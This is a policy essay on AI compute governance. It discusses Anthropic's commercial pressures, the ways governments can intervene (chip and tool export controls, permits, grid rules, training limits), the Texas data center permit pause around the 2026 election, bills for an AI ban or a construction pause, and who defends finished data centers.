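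Several of Anthropic's decisions went against its short-term commercial interest. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this loses it business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the policy among several possible reasons for the company's slower third-quarter growth.

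Anthropic may be an unusual case. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Anthropic also made these decisions while its revenue was growing quickly and investors were eager to invest. Commercial pressure can favor caution, too. Bove points out an open fight with the government could have disrupted Anthropic's share sale, which gave the company a reason to accept more testing before future releases.

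There is clearer evidence that competition discourages AI developers from slowing down than that debt does. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz reads its later prospectus as confirming that it won't slow down alone. A company with no fixed payments could have the same worry about losing customers to competitors.

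The need to earn money from finished machines may already have affected who uses them. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own AI business. In *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, Parekh (2026) attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company, reported in October, to its AI business. Musk's public explanation for the rental was that Anthropic had impressed him, and nobody outside SpaceX knows how much the money mattered.

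A company would also have little reason to publish evidence that it had shortened a safety test to pay a bill, so the lack of a known case is only modest evidence that the pressure is weak. This is especially true because developers have so far had plenty of demand and easy access to capital. The pressure would be greater in a slump, when companies would have idle machines, less cash and more to gain from any model they could sell.

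## Government action before and after the money is committed

A government can intervene at any stage, from the machines that print chips to the models that run on them. In June 2026 US officials intervened at the last stage, when they made Anthropic withdraw two finished models. Most other measures apply earlier, to factories, chips, land or power, and those at the earliest stages take years to change how much compute is in operation.

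### Six places to intervene

| Instrument | When it affects working capacity | What it can't reach | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chipmaking tools | After 2–3 years | Machines already delivered | Older machines |
| Export controls on chips | Within months | Chips already installed | Smuggling, slower chips, renting chips abroad |
| Land and power permits | Within months if a site is nearly ready, otherwise 1–2 years | Sites that already have permits | Lighter permits, another state |
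| Grid rules | At once for running sites, years for new ones | Sites that never connect | On-site gas |
| Construction moratoria | After 1½–2½ years | Usually, work already approved | Another state, or starting early |
| Limits on training | Never; they restrict what the machines may do | Models already trained | Better methods, training abroad |

Controls on chipmaking tools are powerful because only ASML can supply EUV machines. But a fab takes two or three years to install a machine and bring it to full output, so blocking a delivery does not affect working compute until then. The Dutch government began blocking exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. By 2023 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was making 7-nanometer chips on older equipment.

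Chip controls take effect sooner because chips are the last expensive part of a data center to arrive. When the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that complied, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Customers in China can also rent chips located in other countries.

Permits give officials the most influence just before a site opens, as with the finished but unpowered buildings at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, but developers may look for an easier permit. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* describes how companies in Texas use a light-touch approval to build gas plants for AI. University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* explains the legal dispute. A company can avoid a much fuller review by promising to keep its plant's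 emissions just under 250 tons a year. Environmental groups argued in 2025 that some Texas grid plants with such permits were in fact major polluters. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has since raised similar concerns about data centers.

Grid rules are unusual because they also apply to machines that are already running. A Texas law of June 2025 requires sites of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and to cut their electricity use during shortages, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development* adds that the grid operator can order a site disconnected if the site puts the grid in immediate danger. The operator can use this authority only to keep the grid stable, and cannot use it on a campus that generates all its own electricity.

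### What a government can know in time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies they can correct cheaply, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

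The local effects of data centers don't fit the dilemma well, because a government can learn about them early. Before construction starts, a developer knows roughly how much power and water it wants and how much gas it will burn, but it may not volunteer this information. Texas regulators asked 377 companies about their power and water use in 2026, and 28 replied, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). When the state made grid connections depend on an audit, it received answers for 433 of 465 projects. Governments therefore have their best chance to learn about a project while its developer still needs something from them.

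The effects of AI fit the dilemma better. Nobody can tell from a building permit whether a campus will train a dangerous model, run models for office workers or, like Colossus 1, end up running a competitor's chatbot. A government that blocks the campus blocks both the useful and the harmful uses.

Government control doesn't always become harder with time. Removing a campus after it opens would waste billions of dollars, but officials can still stop a model within hours, as they did in June. This works only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Officials also need to notice the danger in time. If AI progress accelerated as suddenly as in *AI 2027*, a limit on total compute might be worth having even though the government had set it without knowing what it would prevent.

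### Texas stops and restarts

Texas spent a decade attracting data centers. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, signed a 20-year sales-tax exemption for large ones in 2015. By August 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking requests for more than 474 GW of power, over five times the highest demand it had ever met. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. Residents complained about water, noise and electricity bills, and Abbott faced an election in November.

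On August 3, Abbott told regulators to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects in the queue. The order held up 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. It did not affect data centers that were already operating, as the law firm Linklaters points out, or those that planned to generate their own power. El Paso, which has several large projects, isn't on the ERCOT grid.

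Abbott closed much of this gap on September 21. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he ordered the state's environmental agency, TCEQ, to issue no permits for data center projects. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups still found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. An automated filing system had cleared some of them, so TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and went back to paper filing.

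On November 3, Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the election. Abbott's office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and TCEQ resumed issuing permits within days (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). TCEQ didn't wait for ERCOT's findings, which ERCOT doesn't plan to publish until December 10.

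In that first week, the state approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers. By Thomas's count, data centers in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, and TCEQ could approve another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027.

Hinojosa has promised to stop new permits again until the legislature passes stronger protections. She wants to end developers' subsidies and require developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water. Bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on September 1, so a pause lasting until then would run for more than seven months. As governor she can replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility commission, but she can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, so at first she will have to work with Abbott's appointees.

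### Projects caught halfway

The pause had little effect on the largest campuses under construction. TCEQ issued the full gas permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier almost four weeks before December 15, the date it had expected before the pause began.

SpaceX began installing mobile gas turbines at a new campus near Brownsville before it had permission, according to satellite images described in Thomas's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (2026). The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality then gave it one of the first permits after the pause in permitting, for 35 turbines totaling about 750 megawatts.

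Anthropic is more exposed. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for it about an hour south of Dallas, and Google has guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus arrange a $15 billion loan. The campus is supposed to run on 1,600 MW of its own gas power, with no utility connection. Nexus has a permit for about 490 MW, less than a third of that. It has applied for much more, but Thomas sees no way for the second permit to arrive in time. If Hinojosa stops new permits, Nexus could open part of the campus, and Anthropic would have to wait for the rest or find other capacity.

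A new pause would have little effect on 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, count 33.8 GW of data centers due that year in the 20 leading states, and about three-quarters of it is already under construction. Most of the 62.2 GW they expect for 2028 hasn't started, and they call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the American build-out. (Their totals probably include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI.)

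That risk may be smaller than it looks. Texas has about a quarter of the country's planned AI capacity, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). A quarter of 62.2 GW is about 16 GW. Developers in the state hold permits for more than 20 GW of gas plants that they haven't started to build. That is enough in total to power all of the planned capacity without another permit, but each permit belongs to one site, and many sites have no customer or turbines yet. A freeze would therefore hurt particular projects, like the Nexus campus, more than the state's total.

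If chips are still scarce in 2028, those meant for stalled Texas sites will go to other states. Redirecting them will be harder if many states pause data center construction at once. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* reports that in 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. Thomas, in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (2026), expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not the end of the boom.

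Hinojosa campaigned on a pause for months and then had to wait 11 weeks to take office, so developers and Abbott's administration had time to get permits approved before a pause could begin. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen think this rush will harden Democrats' demands and make an early deal with developers less likely.

### Build faster, stop, or control the chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more of the world's compute. They fear that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI for repression and hide its failures. Their financial model compares a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, and the ranking depends largely on how long a project takes. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with a typical project taking 22 months, and the United States second, with 24. Germany comes last, with 42.

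Doubling the price of electricity would cost the American data center $441 million over its life, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost it $338 million. Both are less than the cost of a one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to offer faster approvals instead of subsidies, and to ask for something in return, such as clean energy or investment in the grid. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has taken a similar approach, as Levy reports in *Shapiro puts conditions on fast-track perks for data centers amid community backlash* (2026). Hinojosa wants to impose both a seven-month pause in Texas and the loss of tax incentives. On the same figures, the pause would cost a developer about as much as losing the incentives.

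Critics can object that if every democracy builds faster, the world will get more powerful AI sooner and have less time to make it safe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that they want to change who is ahead, not speed up the whole build-out. This reply holds only while chips are the main shortage. If power becomes scarcer than chips, faster permits will increase total construction, and the critics will be right. Another problem for the argument is that the fastest country in the ranking isn't a democracy. In the model, the United States would overtake it only by finishing a typical project nine months sooner.

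Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that is far more capable than people or has certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the technology. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause data center construction nationwide, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

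The two bills would take effect at very different speeds. A construction pause would not affect most of the capacity due in 2027, and developers could keep training better models on it. A development pause would immediately slow research on existing machines. It would also need a clear line between permitted and forbidden AI. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill draws this line in the wrong place. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

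Critics also object that other countries would carry on. A supporter could answer that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's leading AI compute in 2025 and that nobody else could replace it quickly, because so few companies make the chips. Other countries would therefore need time to catch up, though perhaps not much. Measurements by Whitfill and colleagues suggest that a developer with a tenth of the compute is only about 11 months behind if its methods are equally good. A pause of more than a year would probably need an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides kept it.

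*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or methods, which anyone can copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and chipmakers can refuse to sell them. Officials could steer computing capacity toward safer uses, require chips that enforce certain limits automatically, or keep a register of chips to see who can train large models.

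However, a limit on training calculations weakens as methods improve. If methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could stay under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and still train a model that would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> today. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain for such thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), answer that a threshold should only pick out models that need a closer look. The European Union's AI Act uses one roughly in this way, with extra duties for models trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Heim and Koessler's argument is a convincing defense of a reporting rule but a weaker one of an outright cap.

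Sastry and colleagues also warn that these powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control in a few hands, and they advise exempting small users. Nvidia objected in 2025 that hackers could exploit any off switch built into its chips. A feature that only confirms a chip's location would avoid most of that danger and still make smuggling harder.

New hardware rules could still reach most of the world's compute, even though 40 million H100-equivalents are already running. In the central forecast, today's chips will make up only about a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2029. If every chipmaker added a feature required by the rules in 2027, most compute would have it within a year or two. Designing the feature would take time, and Chinese manufacturers might refuse to add it, but because compute is growing quickly, the chips already installed are a smaller obstacle than they would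 be in a slower industry.

### Who defends a finished data center

Companies that have spent billions have a strong reason to fight later limits, and workers and towns that depend on them might too. The clearest case is Hill County in rural Texas, which in May 2026 banned data center construction for up to a year. A developer sued for $100 million, saying the county had exceeded its legal authority. Two weeks after adopting the ban, the commissioners voted unanimously to drop it (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*). They replaced it with a checklist for developers, which the county's top official thought was on firmer legal ground. In nearby Hood County, commissioners voted down a moratorium after a state senator warned that they had no power to pass one.

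Campaign money had less effect. Elon Musk spent at least $474 million on the midterms, including $224 million in Texas, and Abbott still lost. But nearly all the Texas money went to a Senate race, and Musk has many interests besides data centers, so this is weak evidence either way. Bickerton also cites a Newsweek analysis that found members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them, though a bad year for Republicans may explain some of the difference.

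Few people have jobs to defend once a data center is finished. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers that guaranteed a total of 465 jobs. That is about 14 jobs per data center, and more than $2 million in lost taxes per job. Construction employs far more people. At the June groundbreaking of OpenAI's campus in Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer promised 2,500 construction jobs, according to E&E News' *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers*. Construction workers have more reason to support new projects than to defend finished ones.

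Tax breaks also weaken local support, because a town that collects little tax from a data center would lose little if it closed. Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centers costs the state more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026), and 23 state senators back a bill to repeal it. Governments could become more protective of data centers when the breaks expire and the centers start to pay more tax.

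So far, building more data centers seems to have created opponents faster than supporters. In an August poll of Texas voters, 57 percent opposed a data center in their community and 30 percent supported one. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or went against development. Places with bitter disputes are the most likely to hold such votes, so the results exaggerate national opposition, but a Gallup survey in March found that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their area.

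Past investment has still influenced which limits politicians propose. Public Citizen wants a moratorium on all data center construction in Texas, including work in progress. Hinojosa, who burned a copy of the tax-break law in a campaign video, promises only to stop new permits. New York's year-long pause also applies to new sites. Stopping approved projects would invite more lawsuits like the one in Hill County, with far larger sums at stake.

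Owners of finished machines would lose more from limits on training than from a ban on new construction. A construction ban would not affect a data center that already has a permit, and its owner may even profit from the resulting shortage. But if Congress capped training, Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers their minimum payments and would have fewer ways to use what it was paying for. A developer that rented its compute by the month could rent less. Long contracts therefore give AI companies a financial reason to oppose training limits, even if their leaders favor slower progress in principle.
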